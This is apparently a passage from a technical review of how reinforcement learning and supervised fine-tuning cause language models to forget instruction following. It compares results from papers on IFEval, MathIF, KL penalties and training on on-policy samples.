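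| Code RL | No | 83.1 / 41.8 | 90.7 / 38.1 | 81.8 / 41.0 |
| Software-engineering RL | No | 83.7 / 41.4 | 90.2 / 40.8 | 81.9 / 41.7 |

The last three stages contained no instruction data. From the end of instruction RL to the end of training, IFEval scores changed by +0.4, −0.2 and +0.6 points in the three models, and IFBench scores by −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3. Single stages changed the scores by up to 3 points in either direction, which Wang and colleagues attribute mostly to noise in the evaluation and to the choice of checkpoint. They used no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why the scores stayed stable.

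This is the strongest evidence against the idea that instruction following steadily decays when nothing rewards it. But RL with an explicit checker had just strengthened these models' instruction following, over about 800 steps for the thinking models and 3,000 for the unified one. Instruction following learned only in SFT could be more fragile. The mathematics and code rewards also penalized thinking in a language other than the prompt's, so they still enforced one requirement on the form of the output. The thinking models are the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues scored the unified model on IFEval without thinking, while mathematics RL rewarded the answer it gave after thinking.

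The largest fall came right after SFT, during RL from human feedback, which uses a reward model to train on preferences. IFEval scores fell by 20.8, 20.7 and 13.6 points, while scores on ArenaHard, where a judge model compares open-ended responses, rose by 16 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues say IFEval scores fell because the training prompts resembled IFEval's and because the qualities people prefer in a response can conflict with strict constraints. IFBench scores, which were already low, rose slightly in the same stage.

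The contrast suggests that a conflicting reward on similar prompts does much more damage than training on unrelated tasks. But mathematics RL always came after instruction RL, which had strengthened instruction following and may have limited the damage. Running mathematics RL directly after SFT, and measuring IFEval scores before and after, would distinguish between these explanations.

*DeepSeek-R1* comes closer to that test. It gives IFEval scores for several development checkpoints, but they don't form a single line of training.

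| Checkpoint | Started from | Training | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model | RL on reasoning tasks | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model | SFT on thousands of conversational reasoning examples | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on tasks that a rule can check | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model | SFT on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them outside reasoning | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL, with general instruction data in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 83.3 |

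The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most relevant comparison. RL raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while IFEval rose by 0.3 points, much less than its standard error of almost 2 points. The Turkish-thinking model described earlier also kept its IFEval score through a similar stage. DeepSeek's model had mixed results on general response quality between Dev1 and Dev2, with ArenaHard falling from 77.0 to 73.2 and AlpacaEval rising from 50.1 to 55.8.

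However, Dev1 had little training specific to instruction following to lose. Its SFT data consisted of reasoning problems with readable, conversational solutions, and DeepSeek-AI doesn't describe adding constraints such as word limits. The RL stage also rewarded thinking in the target language and used a weak KL penalty.

The other rows are less useful. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the SFT that produced Dev3 started again from the base model, not from Dev2's weights, so the rise from Dev2 to Dev3 doesn't show that SFT restored what Dev2 had lost. Between Dev3 and R1, the table has no score for step 1,300, just before the instruction data was added, so instruction following could have fallen and recovered between the two scores.

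### Instructions attached to mathematics problems

If forgetting is mistaken task inference, it should be worst for instructions attached to mathematics problems, and IFEval's general prompts might not reveal it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark for this case. It attaches one, two or three constraints to each of 420 problems, which range from primary-school exercises to AIME. A program can check all 15 kinds of constraint, which include a word limit, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase. MathIF's hard and soft accuracy correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. The mathematical answer is scored separately from the constraints.

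Fu and colleagues tested how well 23 reasoning models follow instructions. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of only 50.7%. Models whose reasoning came from SFT alone scored between 17.1% and 42.6%. Among models trained with RL, Qwen3-32B scored 43.8%, QwQ-32B 40.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 15.5%. These models differ in size, pretraining and data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of RL. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, was trained with RL directly from a base model, so it had no instruction tuning to lose.

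Fu and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models built from them and found that the reasoning models scored 12 to 23 points lower on IFEval. However, all three reasoning models were produced by SFT, so these results are covered in the next section, which compares SFT with RL.

Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 models, using about 40,000 mathematics problems for RL and 18,000 long worked solutions for SFT. The table shows how many of the 420 MathIF problems each model answered while meeting every constraint, calculated from its hard accuracy.

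| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT, then RL | After RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 |

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning changed the number of compliant answers by at most three. That is weak evidence about forgetting, because the fine-tuning taught mathematical solutions rather than instruction following and had already lowered compliance to about 8%. At that level, much of the remaining compliance may be accidental.

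RL alone lowered the count in all four models, but the drop was sizeable only in Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 problems to 44. When the reward for that model also included a bonus of 0.1 for using the thinking markers, the count fell only to 61. The same bonus made little difference in the two mathematics models, and it may have helped Qwen2.5-7B partly by chance.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B can be set beside Wei and colleagues' run from the same model. They found a gain of 7.9 points on IFEval, while Fu and colleagues found a loss of eight problems on MathIF, or 1.9 points. A difference in this direction is what mistaken task inference predicts, but the loss on MathIF is within sampling error and the two teams used different training data. Wei and colleagues also ran MathIF themselves, on a separate Qwen3 model after 720 steps of mathematics RL. Across 290 problems with 16 responses each, full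 compliance was 25.0% before RL and 25.3% after, while correct answers rose from 35.9% to 47.2%. So compliance didn't fall even on prompts that resembled the training data. (A companion test of thinking text comes up in a later section.)

Adding constraints to the prompt lowered accuracy on math problems in 21 of the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.3%. If developers use such prompts in RL and reward only the answer, the reward might conflict directly with instruction following, because responses that ignore the constraints might be correct more often and so earn more reward. This particular pressure is absent when the RL prompts contain no constraints.

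### Response length during RL

The MathIF experiment most relevant to this question starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that learned to reason by SFT on a larger model's responses. Fu and colleagues trained it further by RL on mathematics and varied only the maximum response length. Responses that exceeded the limit were cut off and received no reward.

| Maximum length in RL (tokens) | Problems with every constraint met, of 420 | Soft accuracy | Average mathematics score |
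|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 72 | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 69 | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 | 71 | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 60 | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Soft accuracy fell with each increase in the limit. Hard accuracy was less regular, and its drop from 72 to 60 is not much larger than chance could produce with one response per problem. Still, all four runs used the same data and rewarded only correct answers, and compliance rose in the run that forced the model to be brief. If the pattern is real, the effect of RL on instruction following depends partly on how long it teaches the model to think.

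Fu and colleagues grouped responses by the length of their thinking text, and compliance was also lower in the groups with longer thinking. But harder problems lead to longer thinking, so difficulty could explain the lower compliance. Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 71% of the primary-school problems but on only 20% of the AIME problems.

An experiment on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model avoids that confusion. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, the experimenters added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On the primary-school problems, soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. The weights and the problems stayed the same, so the extra thinking caused the decline.

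Repeating the constraints at the end of the thinking text partly restored instruction following. In Qwen3-32B, hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore follow many of the instructions it had ignored.

### Lower compliance without any training

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) show how much reasoning can affect instruction following in ordinary instruction-tuned models. They had each model answer IFEval prompts directly, then had it reason step by step before answering, and scored only the final answer. The table gives instruction-level loose accuracy.

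| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Mixtral was the only model to improve. Both columns used the same weights, so forgetting explains none of these differences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 16 points from a change of prompt, far more than the Nemotron models lost in any stage of mathematics, code or software RL. On ComplexBench, which tests instructions that depend on one another, reasoning lowered every model's score, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost less than one point.

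Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to find what went wrong. Reasoning helped with structured formats such as JSON and with awkward word requirements, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model planned the content carefully but forgot a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. They also found that models paid less attention to the instruction's tokens when writing an answer after reasoning, a possible mechanism discussed in a later section.

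Li and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training a separate classifier to decide which prompts needed reasoning. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 59.0% to 69.7% without changing the model.

A reasoning model that scores below a non-reasoning one may therefore not have lost any ability to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% in the same evaluation, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but the two models differ in training and in whether they generate reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between such pairs are not fully controlled.

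The same problem can affect a comparison of one model before and after RL, because RL on mathematics often makes the model think for longer. If compliance then falls, users do experience the drop, and it counts as forgetting in the broad sense used here, but the model may still follow instructions as well as before when it thinks briefly. Scoring both checkpoints with thinking switched off, and again with thinking held to the same length, would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

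## Does further supervised tuning forget more than reinforcement learning?

Further supervised tuning usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, often by a wide margin. The IFEval losses in the Turkish-thinking model and in the reasoning models that Fu and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned counterparts all came from SFT. But neither comparison used SFT and RL on the same task, so the method alone may not explain the losses. A fairer test is to train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with RL, and measure what each copy has lost once it has learned the new task.

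### The same prompts, three ways of training

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came close to that test. They took four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion) and trained each on one of three tasks. These were IFEval-style instructions, the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each copy learned in one of three ways:

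- SFT on answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- Self-SFT on the starting model's own answers, sampled five per prompt before training began.
- GRPO, with new answers sampled at every step and a reward of 1 or 0.

For both kinds of SFT, Chen and colleagues kept only answers that passed the check used for the RL reward. They then tested each model on five other benchmarks: the two tasks it had not trained on, the mathematics benchmark MATH and two sets of safety prompts. Each cell below gives the gain on the trained task, then the average change on the other five benchmarks, in points. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO.

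| Model | Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
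| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

The Llama model trained on MMLU shows the contrast best. It learned more from GRPO than from SFT, yet its scores on the other benchmarks didn't drop after GRPO and dropped by 38.5 points on average after SFT. A difference in how much the model learned therefore can't explain why SFT caused more forgetting here. It may explain part of the gap in the instruction rows, where SFT gained 7 points more than GRPO.

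When Chen and colleagues cut Self-SFT's learning rate to a tenth, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* describes the same trade-off in image classification. High learning rates increased both accuracy and forgetting in SFT, while GRPO forgot little at any setting.

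For instruction following, the MMLU and Countdown rows matter most, because IFEval is one of the five benchmarks left out of training in those runs. Chen and colleagues report only the average of the five, so the loss on IFEval alone is unknown. If IFEval had not fallen in the Llama model trained on MMLU, the other four benchmarks would have had to lose an average of 48 points. That is possible but unlikely, because the model also got much worse at ordinary conversation. Its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. It was 41.2% after RL on MMLU and 42.0% after RL on Countdown. A model that never wins a comparison has probably stopped answering requests in a usable form, and few such responses would pass an instruction check.

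*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an IFEval score on its own. Supervised fine-tuning on internal company documents, which had nothing to do with following instructions, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 85% to 45%. The researchers did not run RL on the same material, and training on raw documents differs from training on answers to prompts.

Two features of Chen and colleagues' experiments limit how far their results apply to a habit taught by SFT. The starting models had already been through preference training, and the Qwen models through RL as well, so SFT was not the only source of the behaviour that further training could weaken. The runs were also short, at two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, or a few hundred steps. The SFT habit that Wei and colleagues tracked disappeared only late in an RL run, so an average that is flat after a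 short run might not stay flat in a longer one.

### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the direction of the KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal model for the new task. The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, averages over the ideal model's responses, so it is large if the trained model gives very low probability to responses the ideal model would write. The reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, averages over the trained model's responses, so it is large only if the trained model writes things the ideal model wouldn't.

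Suppose the ideal model opens half its responses with "To solve" and half with "Answer:", while the trained model always opens with "To solve". The reverse KL is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because everything the trained model writes is acceptable. The forward KL is infinite, because the trained model gives no probability to half of what it should write. Minimising forward KL therefore makes a model cover all the clusters of good responses, called modes, while minimising reverse KL can leave it in one of them.

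SFT minimises forward KL. If the example responses come from $\pi^*$, the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. For RL with a KL penalty, the ideal model is the starting model $\pi_0$ with its probabilities reweighted by reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the reverse KL and rearranging gives

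$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)\;=\;-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The left side is the RL objective. The last term is fixed, so maximising the objective means minimising reverse KL. Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of $\beta=0.05$, so a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by $e^{20}$, about 485 million. The ideal model is then almost exactly the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

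If RL settles in one mode, it could easily abandon the old ones and so forget more than supervised tuning. Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each "response" is a single number. The target distribution has two bell curves, one centred at −3 for old behaviour, with 75% of the probability, and one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured how much of each curve the model covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training when coverage of the new curve had risen by 0.9.

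In the first version, the model is a single bell curve that starts over the old behaviour. It has to move to learn the new task, and it forgets heavily with both methods. Coverage of the old curve fell by 0.64 with forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, and by 0.70 with reverse KL. This slight advantage for forward KL matches the intuition.

In the second version, the model starts with two bell curves. One roughly covers the old behaviour, and the other lies at 0.5, between the old behaviour and the new task. Training with forward KL at a high learning rate stretched the second curve towards the new task, then moved probability out of the first, and coverage of the old behaviour fell by 0.12. With forward KL at a low learning rate, the model kept the old behaviour but failed to learn the new one. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely in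 place. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble this version because such models already have many modes before fine-tuning. When the researchers moved the new task further from the second curve, the model trained with reverse KL began to forget as well.

However, the simulation has one distribution for everything, so any probability the new task gains has to come from somewhere else. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so a better MMLU answer takes no probability away from a comma-free poem. Any loss on the poem has to come through the shared weights or through the model treating one kind of prompt as another, and the simulation's bell curves represent neither weights nor prompts. The simulation shows that reverse KL needn't forget more, but it doesn't explain why SFT on MMLU lowers a language model's score elsewhere by 38.5 points.

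### Fresh samples matter more than the algorithm

GRPO differs from ordinary SFT in several ways, so Chen and colleagues removed two of its features in turn, the KL penalty and the comparison within groups. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, as the next section describes.

To remove the group comparison, they used REINFORCE, which multiplies each response's gradient by its raw reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, it raises the probability of correct responses, while wrong ones contribute nothing to the update. REINFORCE learned much less than GRPO on most tasks, but forgot no more than GRPO in the MMLU and Countdown runs. On instructions it forgot somewhat more, losing 7.7 points in the Llama model against 3.4 for GRPO.

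With a reward of 1 or 0, REINFORCE is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers at each step. It differs from Self-SFT only in how recently the model wrote its training data, yet Self-SFT forgot far more. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts. For both Qwen models, on instructions and on MMLU, Iterative-SFT was at least as accurate as SFT on the larger model's answers and forgot little or no more than GRPO. SFT on the responses generated during a GRPO run also came close to GRPO in both accuracy and forgetting.

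In a separate experiment on chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to isolate the two main differences between SFT and RL, which are whether the model trains on its own samples and whether it learns from wrong answers. GRPO does both. A version of REINFORCE uses the model's own samples but only the correct ones. SFT uses another model's correct answers, and SimPO, a preference method, uses correct and incorrect answers from other models. The two methods that used the model's own samples kept earlier abilities about equally well, and the other two lost more. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

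In practice, then, forgetting depends on whether the training data is fresh or stale rather than on whether the method is SFT or RL. Developers usually do supervised tuning on a fixed set of responses from people or other models, so it tends to cause more forgetting.

### Distance on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* that fresh samples reduce forgetting by keeping the model close to where it started. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. The RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by the average score on six benchmarks, including IFEval.

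A single SFT run might look bad only because of a poor learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and earlier benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task while scores on the earlier benchmarks stayed nearly level. With SFT, performance on the new task improved only when those scores fell. The trade-off was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on chemistry showed this trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

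Scores could fall only because the answer format changed. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a measure of whether the same paragraphs stay close neighbours, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56, so SFT had changed how the models represent text unrelated to the task.

They then looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They used the small image classifier mentioned earlier because they could train it about 500 times per method. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it on digits alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing. The digit task accepts any label of the right parity, so any even digit is a correct label for a 4. Many different models can therefore be perfectly accurate on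 digits, and some are much closer to the starting model than others.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task. SFT and RL runs lay on the same curve. A similar fit explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, compared with 96% in the classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noisy estimates.

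They also tested the idea by building an ideal SFT data set. For each digit, they took the starting model's probabilities for the acceptable labels and scaled them up to sum to one, which gives the always-correct model closest to the starting model. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities forgot less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. This is good evidence that, at least in the classifier, forgetting depends on the choice of data rather than the loss function.

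#### Why RL should stay close

The theoretical argument starts from a fact about filtering. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt, $\pi_0(S)$ the starting model's chance of producing one, and $q$ any distribution that produces only correct responses. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log\pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so the closest $q$ makes the first term zero. This $q$ is $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, the starting model's own correct responses in their original proportions. If the model answers the primes question correctly a quarter of the time, the shortest move to perfect accuracy has a length of $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39. Suppose SFT instead teaches it to always reproduce one solution from a larger model, and the starting model gave that solution a probability of one in a billion. The move then has a length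 of $\log 10^9$, or 20.7, which is about fifteen times as far for the same accuracy.

RL with a right-or-wrong reward samples responses from the model and moves it towards the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the fully accurate model closest to the starting one, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. One condition is that each round must fit the correct samples almost exactly, which an ordinary gradient step doesn't do. In a model with one adjustable score per response, the step raises each correct response's score in proportion to its current probability, so common correct responses become more likely relative to rare ones. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that RL made rare successes rarer.

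The proof also covers only the new task. It gives a reason for RL to stay close to the starting model on mathematics prompts, but only the measured correlation links that to intact instruction following. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. One clue is that, in the classifier's training, steps with a larger KL change tended to point closer to the direction that raises the error on clothing.

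### Where the explanations disagree

Chen and colleagues checked the KL relation in their smaller models. Each cell gives the forward KL from the starting model on the trained task, then the average change in points on the other benchmarks.

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instructions | 52.4 / −6.9 | 61.1 / −26.2 | 2.6 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 39.3 / −34.6 | 48.4 / −28.9 | 4.1 / −0.3 |
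| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 796.7 / −25.3 | 1254.7 / −24.2 | 70.6 / +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions | 25.0 / −3.0 | 47.8 / −6.2 | 1.5 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 / −14.0 | 9.2 / −11.9 | 0.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 / −19.5 | 846.6 / −29.5 | 34.9 / −0.9 |

In every row, the GRPO model moved least in KL and forgot least, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Between the two kinds of SFT, the prediction fails in four of the six rows, where the model that moved further forgot less. Across all eighteen results, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so KL explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

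That figure is a somewhat unfair test of the theory because it pools tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and Chen and colleagues estimated each value from only 100 examples. Some of the reversals are also small. But pooling can't explain the MMLU rows, where Self-SFT stayed closer to the starting model than SFT in both cases and still forgot more. KL on the new task seems to separate methods that differ greatly, such as GRPO and SFT, much better than methods that differ moderately. A developer could use it as a warning sign during training but would still need to measure IFEval.

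A third explanation is the size of RL's updates. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven kinds of questions about images, one after another. By the end, scores had fallen from their best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test that is harder than MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the score after GRPO was 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered it to 33.2%, so the drop didn't depend on learning the tasks in sequence.

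The comparison by Lai and colleagues has two weaknesses: SFT's learning rate was ten times that of RL, and RL learned some tasks much less well. On questions about medical images, SFT raised the score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it to 41.3%. A model that learns less may forget less for that reason alone. Not every RL algorithm protected the model, either. Training with ReMax, which compares each response with the model's single most likely one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points in one of two prompt formats.

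To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update as its size in the directions of weight space to which the old tasks are most sensitive. Under several assumptions, they derive

$$\text{expected risk of an RL update}=\mathrm{Var}(r)\times\text{risk of an SFT update}+\text{error}$$

For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the responses are correct, and falls to 0.0475 when 95% are correct. The risk of forgetting would then be smaller with RL than with SFT on every prompt, and very small on prompts the model almost always answers correctly.

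The derivation uses the reward minus a baseline. GRPO, the algorithm Lai and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, also divides by the standard deviation. This cancels the variance, which is the protective factor in the formula. Adam's rescaling would weaken that factor further.

Chen and colleagues' REINFORCE runs test the same idea. REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, so by the same reasoning its risk is proportional to $p$ instead of $p(1-p)$, which makes it twenty times higher at 95% accuracy. Yet REINFORCE forgot roughly as little as GRPO on two of the three tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the form of the update is not what protects the model. The form may still play a smaller part, because REINFORCE did forget more on the instruction task.

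### SFT on a model's own samples

The results for self-SFT are hard for every account here to explain. Self-SFT trains a model on its own correct answers from before the training, which, by the filtering argument, come from the fully accurate distribution closest to the starting model. In the classifier, SFT on data from such a distribution caused less forgetting than RL. But in Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama model, self-SFT on MMLU lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 34.6 points, more than SFT on a larger model's answers did.

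Thinking Machines ran an even purer version. They sampled responses to the *Tülu 3* prompts from Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and kept all of them, right or wrong. Then they trained Qwen3-32B on these responses by SFT. The model had nothing new to learn. At the start, the average gradient over all possible responses is exactly zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

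Even so, the IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate Thinking Machines tried. When they reduced the learning rate steadily to zero, the score stopped falling but didn't return to its original level. They plot the decline without stating its size, so it is hard to compare with the 40 points that Qwen3-8B lost when trained on company documents.

Their explanation is that the gradient is zero only on average. Any real batch contains a few hundred particular responses, and fitting those moves the model slightly in a random direction. The samples then come from an earlier version of the model, and the mismatch grows as training continues. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT would drift more, because it trains on the same few answers twice. With five long texts per prompt, the model can lower its loss by memorising them without learning the distribution they came from. The classifier has only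 ten possible outputs, so a modest number of samples describes its distribution well. That may be why SFT on ideal data worked for the classifier and failed in language models.

Sampling noise can't fully explain the forgetting, because REINFORCE also learns from small random batches of the model's own responses, and it forgot little. Old samples should even have an advantage, since the original model fits them best and training on them should pull a drifting model back. The learning rate may account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained their smallest models at 0.0001, twenty times the rate for the larger ones, and Thinking Machines chose its rate for learning company documents, not for preserving existing abilities. Running both methods from the same model, with equal learning rates and numbers of samples, and scoring IFEval separately would show how much of the protection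 comes from fresh samples and how much from smaller steps.

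## How much does a KL penalty protect instruction following?

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a model will keep following instructions after RL on mathematics, because the trainer computes the penalty only on the mathematics prompts. It can still help, since it limits changes to weights that the model uses for all prompts. In experiments, a penalty strong enough to reduce forgetting has usually also reduced how much the model learned. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below compares IFEval scores after mathematics RL with and without the penalty.

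### What the penalty measures

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic case for a KL penalty. When the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is 0, the RL objective depends only on expected reward, so two models with the same reward count as equally good even if one has lost every other skill. When $\beta$ is above 0, the objective favours the one closer to the starting model.

In the usual implementation, as Lambert describes it, the model being trained writes a response, that model and the reference model each assign a probability to every token, and the trainer adds up the differences in log-probability. Because these responses all answer RL prompts, Phan and colleagues conclude that the penalty can't guarantee that the model keeps its broader abilities.

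Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, turn this argument into a bound. Let $J_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ be a model's average reward on an old task and $B$ the range of that reward, which is 1 for a pass-or-fail check. If $\pi_0$ is the model before the new training and $\pi$ the model after it, then

$$\big|J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{old}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]}$$

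The average on the right is over prompts from the old task, so KL on the new task can replace it only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. The bound is also loose, since a KL of 0.02 already permits a 10-point drop.

### The opening example with a penalty

In the constructed example of openings, RL raised the preference $b$ for the default opening from 1 to 5, and compliance with "Give the answer first" fell from 88% to 12%. On a mathematics prompt without the instruction, the default opening's probability rises from 73.1% to 99.3%. The KL divergence from the starting model is

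$$0.993\,\log\frac{0.993}{0.731}+0.007\,\log\frac{0.007}{0.269}\;\approx\;0.28\text{ nats}$$

(KL is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms.) At $\beta=0.05$, this reduces the reward by 0.014, so a gain of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy is enough to offset it.

On a prompt with the instruction, the same change in $b$ gives

$$0.119\,\log\frac{0.119}{0.881}+0.881\,\log\frac{0.881}{0.119}\;\approx\;1.52\text{ nats}$$

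The KL divergence on the instruction-following prompts is 1.52 nats, more than five times the 0.28 nats on the mathematics prompts, and the penalty for it would lower the reward by 0.076 if the trainer computed it. Under the bound, instruction following could fall by up to 87 points at 1.52 nats, and it actually falls by 76. Using the 0.28 nats instead would give a limit of 37 points, less than half the actual fall.

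But the penalty still affects compliance in this example, because both kinds of prompt share the same $b$. Suppose responses with the default opening are correct 20 percentage points more often, and training can change only the choice of opening. The penalized objective is then highest when $b$ has risen by $0.2/\beta$.

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Rise in $b$ at the optimum | Compliance with the instruction |
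|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 20 | about 0% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 12% |
| 0.12 | 1.7 | 58% |

DeepSeek-AI used the smallest coefficient, and the others come from experiments described below. A real run may end long before it reaches the optimum, particularly with a weak penalty. Coefficients also don't transfer exactly between papers. For example, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which usually strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. Still, the table shows that a penalty on the wrong prompts can protect compliance if it is strong enough, and that typical values may be far too weak.

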